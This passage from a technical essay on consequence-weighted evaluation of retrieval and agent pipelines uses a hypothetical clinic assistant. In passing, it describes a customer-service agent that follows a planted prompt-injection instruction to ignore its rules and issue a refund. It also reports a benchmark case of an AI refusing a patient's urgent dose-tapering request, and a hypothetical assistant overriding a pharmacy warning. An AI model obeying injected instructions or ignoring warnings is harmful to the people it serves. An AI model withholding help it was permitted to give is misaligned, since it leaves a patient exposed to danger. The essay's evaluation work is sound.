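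| Run | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest harm (watgoog) | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| Best automatic run (mt5) | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Best run given the answer (vera_mt5_0.5) | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |

The BM25 baseline's results resembled the harmful ranking more than the helpful one. Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022) point out in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* that the run with the lowest harm score retrieved neither helpful nor harmful information. A team that looked only at harm would therefore have picked a search engine that finds almost nothing.

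Subtracting harm from help moves the nearly empty run down to 29th of the 41 automatic runs, still above the BM25 baseline. That rank depends on counting harm and help equally. The run would move into first place among the automatic runs once harm counted about 1.8 times as much as help. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on what people do when a search fails. Someone who finds nothing about ice on burns may ask a pharmacist, but a clinic assistant that finds nothing could delay an urgent order.

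Results from the track also show directly that better relevance scores can accompany more harm. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reports 13 runs from the previous year. All 13 beat the median run on every measure of relevance but were worse than the median on harm. Their nDCG for useful pages was between 0.57 and 0.63, against a median of 0.47, and their harm scores were between 0.083 and 0.149, against a median of 0.075. Among the 13 runs, nDCG and harm correlated at about 0.93. The runs are far from independent, since they all reorder results from the same two search methods. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a page that wrongly recommends a treatment is just as much about that treatment as a page that correctly warns against it.

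### Weights for an agent's tools

An agent can also do harm with its tools, and the damage from a wrong call depends on the tool. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a scale of weights for agents in banks.

| Type of tool | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Data warehouse queries |
| Reads external data | 1.0 | Market data feeds |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Drafts, writes to a test database |
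| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Trades, credit decisions, wire transfers |

When a score adds up the weights of all an agent's tools, many harmless tools can outweigh a few dangerous ones. One agent in the simulated bank only indexes documents, but it has 60 read-only tools with a total weight of 30. A simple score multiplies an agent's potential impact (from 1 to 10) by its autonomy (from 1 to 5), then adds the total weight of its tools. The indexer would score 32, more than the 30.5 for an agent that raises alerts when the bank breaches its limits.

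Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the tool total at 20 and give it less influence:

$$R = 0.6 \times (\text{impact} \times \text{autonomy}) + 0.4 \times \min(\text{tool total},\, 20).$$

The indexer's score becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well below the cutoff of 15.2 for the lowest risk tier. Tools alone can add at most 8 points, so no number of them can move an agent out of that tier. A drawback of this cap is that a fifth wire-transfer tool adds nothing to the score, because four are enough to reach it.

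This scale measures what an agent could do, but a team can also use its weights to score the agent's errors. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes 20 wrong lookups of internal guidance and 3 wrong medication orders per 1,000 runs. The lookups contribute 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the expected loss, and the orders contribute 3 × 5 = 15. Tool-selection accuracy counts every error equally, so the lookups would lower it nearly seven times as much as the orders.

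The clinic should not copy the numbers directly. Nobody can unsend a question to the doctor, so the scale, read literally, gives that question the same weight as an order for a dangerous drug. It also makes an irreversible change only ten times as serious as reading a file. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate their framework on simulated agents rather than records of real losses, so their study provides no evidence that these ratios match actual harm.

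### The objection that weights are arbitrary

The published schemes differ in how much more weight they give a grave error than a minor one. The most serious category outweighs the least serious by 4 to 1 in *IatroBench*'s acuity weights, 10 to 1 in the tool scale and 24 to 1 in *First, do NOHARM*. The schemes weight different things, but a clinic that borrowed the 4 to 1 ratio would choose retriever A, and one that borrowed either of the others would choose B. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a team can pick weights that favor the system it already prefers.

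Even unweighted recall involves a choice of weights, because it gives every missed passage a weight of 1. Few people would defend giving equal weight to a double dose and a spoiled box of syringes. It is more useful to choose weights openly and limit how much the conclusions depend on them.

One way is to report the range of weights for which the conclusion holds. The clinic only needs to agree that a grave miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a minor one, not that it is exactly 100 times as bad. The medical benchmark papers include similar checks. *IatroBench* tested three of its main hypotheses with and without acuity weights and reached the same conclusions. *First, do NOHARM* searched a grid of possible weights and chose the lowest ones for which small changes barely affected the ranking of models (a Kendall's tau of 0.95). A stable ranking doesn't show that the weights are right, because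 a scheme that undervalued every severe harm could also produce one.

The people who would bear the harm should also help set the weights. The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* were mainly specialists used to working in academic medical centres, and patients might judge differently. A patient who lives hours from a hospital may fear a bleed more than someone who lives near one. The clinic could ask patients how many minor errors they would accept to prevent one overdose. If nearly all the answers are above five, they settle the choice of retriever, even if they range from ten to a thousand.

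Some harms are bad enough that a team may not want to trade them against anything. With a weight of 100, preventing 101 spoiled boxes of syringes would justify one extra overdose. A hard limit rules this out. The clinic could reject any retriever with more than 3 grave misses per 1,000 queries, then choose among the rest by expected loss. Retriever A fails this test whatever its recall. But someone still has to pick the limit, and showing that a system stays below it takes a lot of data. B had 2 grave misses in 1,000 queries, which is below the limit, but its true rate could plausibly be about 6 per 1,000.

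### How many runs it takes to find rare harm

In *MAM-AI*, Gemma 4 gave no dangerous answers on the 312 Kenyan cases with two of its three prompts. If the true rate of dangerous answers is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in 312 is $(1-p)^{312}$. To find the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{312} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0096.$$

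Zero dangerous answers in 312 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest rate compatible with seeing no dangerous answers. By the same rule, a team needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous answer to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The other prompts don't triple the sample, because they used the same 312 cases.

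This uncertainty has a large effect on expected loss. A test with no dangerous answers in 312 cases can't distinguish a rate of 0.96% from zero. If a dangerous answer has a weight of 100, that rate adds 960 to the loss per 1,000 queries, nearly as much as retriever A's entire loss.

The comparison of the two retrievers has the same weakness, since most of the loss comes from only 12 grave misses. The 95% interval for grave misses runs from about 5 to 18 for A and from about 0.2 to 7 for B. That puts A's expected loss between roughly 520 and 1,870 and B's between roughly 100 and 800. If both retrievers were equally likely to make grave misses, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence favors B, but a careful team would label more queries before relying on this comparison.

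A team can find more errors for the same effort by sampling risky queries more heavily, then correcting for how common they are. Suppose 5% of the clinic's queries concern patients with poor kidney function. The team labels 400 of those queries and 400 others, and finds 12 grave errors in the first group and none in the second. The estimated overall rate is

$$0.05 \times \frac{12}{400} + 0.95 \times \frac{0}{400} = 0.15\%.$$

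A random sample of 800 queries would have included about 40 kidney patients and probably only one grave error. But finding no grave errors in 400 queries from the group that makes up most of the clinic's work is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.75% in that group. Heavier sampling helps the team measure known dangers but does little to help it find unexpected ones.

### Checking the labels

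All of these calculations depend on errors being labelled correctly, and a judge model often does the labelling. *MAM-AI* tested five candidate judges against physicians. Each judge read answers to health questions and decided whether they met criteria in a physician-written rubric, with 6,853 decisions in total. The table compares three of the judges with a hypothetical one that always says "met", using the decisions on which the physicians agreed.

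| Judge | Overall agreement | When physicians said "met" | When physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

The imaginary judge reaches 85.2% overall agreement without reading anything, because most answers met most criteria. That is higher than the agreement of either GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b, the judge the developers chose. The last column shows why the developers were right to ignore overall agreement. A judge is useful for safety only if it detects failures, and the one with the best overall agreement missed more than half of them.

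The choice between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 is less clear. Averaging the last two columns gives both 76%, so the better judge depends on which mistakes are worse. The developers preferred gpt-oss-120b because its overall rate of "met" labels was closest to the physicians' and because anyone can rerun an open model. A team looking for rare, serious errors might prefer GPT-5, which caught more failures but also raised more false alarms. The test checked the judge only on rubric criteria, not on the separate harm scale used to count dangerous answers.

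False alarms matter more as harm gets rarer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It will flag about 9 dangerous answers and 20 safe ones, so the apparent rate is almost three times the true rate. If a clinician has measured both error rates on a sample, the team can correct the figure:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.9 - 0.02} = 0.01.$$

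Missed cases make the figure too low. The upper limit of 0.96% for Gemma 4 assumes that the judge recognised every dangerous answer. If it recognised only two thirds of them, the limit would be about 1.4%.

A judge can also agree with physicians and still miss harm if the rubric they share defines harm too narrowly. In one *IatroBench* case, a patient has ten days of a sedative left but must wait six weeks to see a psychiatrist, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription.

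The benchmark scored responses with two evaluators. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, gave these refusals an omission score of 2 out of 4. Gemini 3 Flash found no omission harm in 86.6% of the responses across the benchmark where Claude had found some. Two physicians who applied Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini at least about as well as they agreed with each other. The disagreement between the evaluators came from a rule in the rubric that limits the score to 1 when a refusal points the user to usable help. Replacing the judge would not change that rule, so a team has to check its definition of harm as well as the labels.

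Evaluators can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that labels everything "met" gets 0 despite its 85.2% observed agreement.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared the three safety classifiers they used to label harmful answers. Agreement between Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappa with the other two was only 0.48 and 0.47. The three classifiers' rates of flagged answers look fairly similar overall, but not for particular subjects.

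| Subject of the request | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks answers against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None is specifically about fraud, which probably explains why ShieldGemma almost never flagged it. If a bank used ShieldGemma alone, fraud would have an effective weight close to zero, whatever weight the bank had assigned it. Requiring two of the three classifiers to agree, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did, reduces the influence of any one definition. The trends across their test conditions were broadly the same with each classifier, so the choice of classifier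 matters less for comparing set-ups than for estimating how much harm a system does.

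## Tracing harm back to the component that caused it

Expected loss measures how much harm the clinic's assistant does, but the clinic also needs to know which component to fix. The cause is often an earlier step than the one that does the damage. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

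When a clinic's assistant harms a patient by ordering a double dose, the mistake may have happened several steps earlier, in a search query that left out the patient's kidney function. A conventional program usually stops with an error at the point where it breaks, but an agent can carry on without any warning. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a wrong decision at step 7 that surfaces only when later steps fail their tests.

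### Why reading the log is weak evidence

Developers usually look for the cause by reading the log of the run. This takes time and expertise, so researchers have tried using judge models instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test them. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the responsible step in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The judge models' best accuracy was 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the responsible step.

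*DeFA* (2026) describes a Who&When case that shows why it is hard to trace harm to the component that caused it. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and a wrong count appeared at step 19. The experts blamed step 16, although nothing looked wrong until step 19.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores. The table compares random guessing with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026 that read each log one step at a time. The last row is ReCast, a small model that learns to recognise the responsible step from the internal activations of a language model reading the log. Who&When Pro is a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors.

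| Method | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built system | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

The judge still misses the responsible step in more than two thirds of natural failures. Scores on planted errors are much higher, perhaps because a planted error stands out more than one the agent made. Part of ReCast's 91.4% also comes from training on other runs from the same benchmark, whereas its training data for Who&When came from elsewhere.

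Even a perfect score would not prove that a method finds causes, because the three experts made the labels by reading the logs. A high score means that the method agrees with careful readers. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were each unsure about 15% to 30% of them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, in which someone changes the history and runs the agent again.

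An intervention means changing one step of a run and re-running what follows to see whether the outcome changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) surveys attribution methods and ranks interventions as the strongest evidence, followed by methods that trace which information later steps used, and then by indirect signals such as estimated progress towards the goal.

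### Replacing a stage's output with a perfect one

The simplest intervention replaces a stage's output with the correct output before the next stage receives it. Oracle context does this for search, and the same method works at any stage of a pipeline.

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* to find out why coding agents failed at a scientific analysis. The agents had to build a seven-stage pipeline that turns videos of fruit flies into a statistical comparison of how the flies walk. Tracking the flies' positions seemed the likely cause, because every agent failed that stage even when it was the only task. The researchers therefore replaced the tracking with correct data, and then replaced the output of every stage before the last. The table shows each agent's average score on the final comparison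 over three runs, where 1.0 is a pass.

| What the final stage had to work with | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier stages | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct tracking, the agent's other stages | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Correct output from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Correcting the worst stage hardly helped, and all six runs still failed. Correcting everything before the final stage led three of the six to pass. The difference is large, though six runs is a small sample.

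If replacing one stage changes nothing, it can therefore mean either that the stage is harmless or that another fault is enough to ruin the result. Replacing stages cumulatively helps distinguish these cases. The clinic could first give its assistant the right passages, then add a correct statement of the dose. If the order is still wrong, the assistant must be filling in the order form incorrectly.

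Testing a component by itself can also miss faults that appear only when the same agent has more to do. In the same study, Claude Code scored 1.38 at locating points on the flies' bodies when that was its only task, but 0.70 when it had to build the whole pipeline. Errors from earlier stages can't explain the drop, because the researchers tested this stage on separate data. In the longer task, the agents wrote simpler solutions and made formatting mistakes.

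When a model gives a wrong answer, a team may want to know which passage misled it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) gives each document an influence score. The model answers a question many times with all its documents and many times with each document alone. A document's score is how much the answers vary in meaning with all the documents, minus how much they vary with that document alone. A document therefore scores high if the model settles on one meaning when given only that document.

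The researchers planted one false document among the five supplied for each question and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The false document had the highest influence score for 86% of these answers. However, prompting the model to pick out the false document worked about 82% of the time, without the extra computation that influence scores require. Like eRAG, the influence score relies on what each document does alone, so it could miss two passages that mislead the model only when combined.

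### Redrawing a step and re-running the rest

A perfect replacement requires someone to know what the right output was. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, doesn't, because it uses the agent's own randomness. It works in five steps:

1. Record everything the agent saw and did in the harmful run.
2. Choose a step and keep all the earlier ones as they were.
3. Have the same model make that decision again, then let the run continue to the end.
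4. Repeat this many times and count how often the harm still happens.
5. Do the same for every other step.

Imagine that the clinic applies this to one double dose, with 50 re-runs from each step.

| Step redrawn | Re-runs that still end in a double dose |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the patient's record | 38% |
| 2. Write the search query | 40% |
| 3. State the dose | 100% |
| 4. Submit the order | 100% |
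| 5. Confirm to the doctor | 100% |

Steps 1 and 2 seem equally important, but the harm came from the query written at step 2, not from reading the record at step 1. Re-running the agent from step 1 also generates a new query at step 2, and the new query prevents the harm to the patient. Every harmless step before the faulty one will show an effect in the same way, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the effect.

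Shah's solution is to attribute the harm to the latest step where resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. This is the last point at which a different choice could prevent the harm. Here it is the query, because once the wrong passages are in the prompt, the assistant gives the standard dose every time.

This rule can give a different result from the one behind Who&When, which selects the earliest decisive mistake. Suppose the assistant also reviews each order before submitting it, and would notice the wrong dose in 30% of re-runs. Shah's rule would now select the review, while the Who&When rule would still select the query. The clinic could use both results, since the query introduced the error and the review was the last chance to stop it.

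Redrawing also can't find a fault that never varies. If the search ranks an old edition of the guidance first for every wording of the query, redrawing a step won't fix the run, and the failure will seem to have no cause. For such cases, Shah's software can also replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to a different model from a chosen step onward. Here, replacing the old edition with the new one would expose the fault.

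### Repairing a step

Another approach is to correct a step and see whether the failure turns into a success. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. After each correction they work out the rest of the run again, and a step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success:

$$\text{responsibility}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of the three corrections to } s_i \text{ leads to success} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

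If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words. Across four benchmarks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate was highest for school maths problems (52.4%), where a single wrong calculation often makes the answer wrong. It was lowest for SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions (21.9%), because the necessary information was never found in many of those runs. Rewording the assistant's reasoning can't restore a kidney guideline that the search didn't return, so when no correction works, the fault may lie in the search or the collection.

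A successful repair is weaker evidence than it seems that the corrected step caused the error, because the model proposing corrections could see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on a medical browsing benchmark, so some corrections may have supplied the answer instead of fixing a mistake. For example, if a correction inserts "40 mg" into the step just before a medication order, the patient gets the right dose regardless of what caused the original error.

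On both browsing benchmarks, a language model also predicted how the corrected run would have ended, without anyone running it. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs per benchmark by hand and found that about 91% were real on one benchmark and about 86% on the other.

When an agent's behavior varies between runs, counting a step as responsible after one success in three correction attempts can also blame a harmless step. If re-runs succeed by luck 10% of the time, a harmless step has about a 27% chance of being blamed. A team can avoid this by comparing the success rate after correcting the step with the rate after re-running it unchanged.

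### Counting a shared consequence once

A harmful run often contains several errors, some of which only repeat an earlier one. Penalising each separately would count the same harm several times. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, address this with a method called ECHO, which uses a judge model to sort an agent's decisions into four types:

- A **new error** breaks a requirement that the agent could have known about.
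- An **inherited error** builds on an earlier one before there is any sign of the problem.
- A **missed correction** ignores visible evidence of an earlier error that the agent could have fixed.
- A **successful correction** fixes one, with proof that the fix worked.

The judge reads the whole run to find possible errors, but classifies each decision using only what the agent could see at the time, so information that arrived later doesn't count against the agent. The method then splits the penalty for each consequence equally among the new errors and missed corrections that led to it. The table applies the method to a double dose with a loss of 100.

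| Step | Type | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads that the patient has poor kidney function but leaves this out of the query | New error | 50 |
| It states the standard dose, which is all the passages mention | Inherited error | 0 |
| The pharmacy's system warns that the dose may be too high for this patient, and the assistant submits the order anyway | Missed correction | 50 |

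Diao and colleagues chose equal shares as a neutral convention, because one run can't show how much each decision contributed. They built ECHO to train agents, and on a benchmark of customer-service tasks it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9.5 points compared with training on final outcomes alone. This gain shows that the labels are useful for training, but not that the shares match each decision's real effect, which takes repeated runs to measure.

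### Weighting an error by the harm it adds

The methods so far explain single runs. To decide what to fix, the clinic needs to know how much harm each kind of error adds across many runs. The weight of an error $e$ is

$$W(e) = E[\text{loss} \mid e \text{ forced}] - E[\text{loss} \mid e \text{ prevented}],$$

where $E$ is the average over re-runs of the same queries. Forcing an error means putting it into the run deliberately, for example by moving an outdated passage to the top of the search results. Merely comparing past runs with and without the error could mislead, since complicated patients may cause both more search errors and more harm.

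Suppose an overdose has a severity weight of 100. An outdated dose at the top of the results raises the chance of an overdose from 2% to 12%, while a missing background passage raises it to 2.5%.

| Error | Added chance of harm | Weight | Occurrences per 1,000 queries | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated dose ranked first | 10 points | 100 × 0.10 = 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Background passage missing | 0.5 points | 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 | 60 | 30 |

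Missing background passages are 12 times as common as outdated doses, but the outdated doses do more harm in total. A clinic that relied on ordinary recall would conclude that the missing passages matter more, because recall falls every time the search misses one. Recall may not fall at all when an outdated page ranks first, since that page is on the right topic and an annotator could easily have labelled it relevant.

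The weight for the outdated dose is much easier to measure than the weight for the missing passage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the outdated dose's rise from 2% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 100 runs with the error and 100 without. Detecting the missing passage's rise from 2% to 2.5% would take nearly 14,000 of each.

The forced errors should also resemble the natural ones. If outdated pages turn up mainly for drugs that are safe at a wide range of doses, forcing such pages into questions about blood thinners would make the weight too high.

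### Faults that are worse together

Error weights become harder to interpret when faults interact. Suppose the clinic's reranker sometimes ranks the wrong dose first, and its automatic order check sometimes fails. The clinic triggers each fault separately and then both together.

| | Order check works | Order check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reranker works** | 1% | 2% |
| **Reranker faulty** | 3% | 21% |

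Together, the two faults raise the rate of harm by 20 percentage points, from 1% to 21%. When both are present, repairing only the reranker lowers harm to 2%, a drop of 19 points, and repairing only the order check lowers it to 3%, a drop of 18. Those drops add up to 37 points, which is more than the 20 points of harm the faults cause together. If each fault is instead introduced alone into a working system, the reranker fault adds 2 points and the order-check fault adds 1, which leaves 17 of the 20 points unexplained.

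The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing an outcome among interacting causes, averages over the orders in which the faults could arrive. If the reranker fails first, it adds 3 − 1 = 2 points. If it fails second, it adds 21 − 2 = 19. Its share is the average, and the order check's share follows in the same way:

$$\phi_{\text{reranker}} = \frac{2 + 19}{2} = 10.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{check}} = \frac{1 + 18}{2} = 9.5.$$

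The shares add up to 20 points. ECHO's equal split would give 10 each, which is close to the Shapley shares because most of the harm comes from the combination. If the reranker fault alone caused harm in 15% of runs instead of 3%, the Shapley shares would be 16.5 and 3.5, and an equal split would be badly wrong.

A Shapley share is a fair way to divide blame, but it does not predict the benefit of a repair. When both faults are present, fixing only the reranker removes 19 points of harm, although its Shapley share is 10.5. Fixing the order check after that removes 1 more point. The clinic should use the Shapley shares to report where its harm comes from, and the figures in the table to decide what to repair first.

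Components can also interfere with each other even when none is faulty. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score of 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five. The Shapley value, which measures a component's average contribution across the combinations, was +0.177 for tools and −0.029 for planning, so planning made answers worse on average.

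These values depend on the task and the model. On maths problems, the best combination had three components, and self-reflection was clearly useful. The best combination outperformed using all the components by 32% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 19% with the 70-billion-parameter version, but it had no advantage with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Interactions between components affected the results less than the comparison might suggest. A formula that added up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in F1 on HotpotQA, and including every pairwise interaction made its predictions less accurate. Testing components separately may therefore often be good enough for answer quality. Harm is more likely to depend on combinations, because safety checks exist to catch other components' errors. The clinic's order check adds little while the reranker works, so a test that broke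 one component at a time would make the check look almost useless.

### Cost, randomness and real tools

Interventions need many runs. Redrawing each of 20 steps 50 times takes 1,000 re-runs to explain one harmful order. Since a re-run covers about half the steps on average, this takes roughly as much compute as 500 full runs. Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of faults, which is 32 for five faults and 1,024 for ten. Shah reduces this number by sampling random orderings of the faults, but this widens the error bars.

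Reading the logs first to choose which steps to test reduces the number of interventions needed. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that treats each suspicion as a hypothesis, changes the suspected part of the run and checks whether the failure goes away. On one set of logs, ReCast's five highest-ranked steps included the labelled step 78% of the time. Testing only those five steps in a 20-step run would take a quarter as many interventions as testing every step, but it would miss the labelled step in the other 22% of cases.

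A team can also train a model to predict the effect of an intervention. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) did this for a data-analysis agent at an e-commerce company. The system shortens old tool results to save space, so the agent sometimes has to repeat a tool call to recover something the system removed. A small model learned to predict these repeat calls, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 on new runs, and its estimate of each tool result's importance correlated with measurements from actual re-runs. Those measurements covered cost and task success, not harm. Serious harm is much rarer than a repeated tool call, so a model that predicts harm would have far fewer examples to learn from.

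Randomness makes every comparison less certain. If redrawing a step would prevent harm in only 5% of runs, 20 re-runs would fail to show the effect more than a third of the time. Commercial models can also give different outputs for identical prompts, even at the setting that should remove randomness, partly because providers process many users' requests together. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A model on the team's own computer, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, can replay a run exactly.

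Logging can change the system too. CausalFlow requires the agent to record its reasoning as separate, labelled steps, and this lowered accuracy on maths problems from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repairs. Some of the failures CausalFlow explained may not have happened in the original system.

Tools with real effects are a bigger obstacle, because the clinic can't resend medication orders to patients as a test. Liu and Li note that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services prevent a faithful replay from the text of the log. The clinic would need a simulated pharmacy and a saved copy of its records and guidance from the time of the error. The simulation has to copy the behavior that matters. For example, if the simulated pharmacy never issues warnings, the replay can't show whether the assistant ignores them.

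Most of these methods have also had only limited validation. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on small artificial processes with a known cause. It found the decisive step in a three-step process, and it split a failure that required two errors into shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which is nearly correct. These results confirm the calculations, but real agents have longer histories and messier errors, and the demonstrations with an agent used simulated tools. A team can run a harder test by planting a known fault, such as the old edition of the guidance, in a copy of its own system and checking whether the method finds it. Since log readers did much better on planted errors than on natural ones, the team should also fix the causes the method identifies for some real failures and check whether the harm falls.

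### Scoring rules that fix the answer in advance

The way a team scores each step can decide the result before it collects any data. Noorain and colleagues wanted to measure how much an early mistake damages later tool calls and how often a model recovers. They defined the loss from a model's own mistakes as

$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the model builds on its own calls}}{\text{accuracy when it gets a correct history}}.$$

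For the small Llama model, this loss rose from 15% on chains of two calls to 39% on chains of four and 69% on chains of six. A second small model lost 68% on chains of six. None of the 869 calls that followed a mistake matched the answer key, which, taken at face value, means that no model ever recovered from an early mistake.

The scoring rule made that result almost inevitable. Each tool computed its output with constants that the model never saw, so after one mistake the model had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the answer key again. A model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have received the same scores as one that never corrected any.

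The researchers fitted a model of how errors spread, and it underestimated the damage from a mistake. On a scale where 1 means that no later call can be correct, the estimates were 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for another. The scoring rule had already fixed the true value at 1 for both. Standard diagnostics for the fit did not reveal the discrepancy.

The researchers' alternative score credits a model for continuing correctly from a wrong value. They applied it to saved outputs, so they didn't have to run any model again. With this score, the estimated damage from an earlier mistake was 15% for Llama (interval about 2% to 27%) and 32% for the second small model (about 7% to 50%). Both estimates are uncertain, but they are far below the 100% that the original rule imposed.

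The clinic would make the same mistake if it compared every run with one ideal transcript. Suppose the assistant writes a poor query, searches again because the results don't cover kidney function, and orders the correct 40 mg. Everything from the second search on would differ from the transcript, and an exact-match score could mark all those steps wrong. The clinic would then give poor queries a very high error weight even though this patient wasn't harmed. Scoring the order that reached the pharmacy avoids this, because any route to the right dose counts as a success.

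## Choosing which components to score by consequence

Measuring how much harm one kind of error adds can take thousands of runs, and severity labels take up clinicians' time. The clinic can't afford this for every component, and for some it would learn little. Four questions help it choose:

1. Can the component's errors reach an irreversible action?
2. Does a later step catch them?
3. Do they vary widely in severity?
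4. Does the component's ordinary score already track harm?

A consequence-weighted score is worth the extra work when later steps don't reliably catch a component's errors, the effects are hard to undo, some errors are much worse than others, and harm doesn't already fall whenever the ordinary score rises. Errors that are reliably caught or easily undone do little damage, and weighting errors that are about equally bad changes little. If harm already falls whenever the ordinary score rises, the team can keep using that score.

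The second question has to be answered by measurement, because a later step may have the same fault as an earlier one. For example, if the retrieved passages lead the assistant to give a kidney patient the standard dose, a check that reads the same passages will accept that dose. The clinic can plant wrong doses in a test system and count how many the check stops.

### The questions applied to the clinic assistant

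Suppose the clinic has added an approval check, a program that compares each order with the patient's record and holds suspicious ones for a pharmacist. All six components in the table can contribute to a wrong order, so the answer to the first question is yes for each of them.

| Component | Does a later step catch its errors? | Range of severity | Does its ordinary score track harm? | How to score it |
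|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Rarely, since nobody sees the missing passage | Syringe storage to a double dose | No, recall counts every miss equally | By consequence |
| Reranker | Rarely | Same as the retriever | No, nDCG treats all irrelevant passages alike | Together with the retriever, on what reaches the prompt |
| Answer writer | Sometimes, if the doctor reads the answer before the drug is given | A clumsy phrase to a missing warning | Partly, faithfulness detects inventions but not omissions | Faithfulness, plus a weighted list of required facts |
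| Tool selector | Sometimes, if the wrong tool is the order tool | A needless search to a needless order | No, accuracy counts every step equally | By consequence, using a severity weight for each tool |
| Argument filler | Only if the approval check does | A wrong start time to a wrong dose | No, slot-filling accuracy counts every slot equally | By consequence, first |
| Approval check | No | A delayed order to an overdose | No, accuracy counts a missed overdose like a false alarm | By consequence, first |

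The clinic should start with the argument filler and the approval check, because their errors have the fewest chances of being caught. It can score the retriever and reranker together by checking which important passages reach the prompt, so it doesn't have to label the same queries twice.

The answers depend on how the clinic uses the assistant. If a doctor had to sign every order, the doctor might catch many more errors, though one who signs fifty in a row may not read them closely. If the assistant only answered questions about opening hours and syringe storage, ordinary recall would be enough.

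### How thin the evidence is

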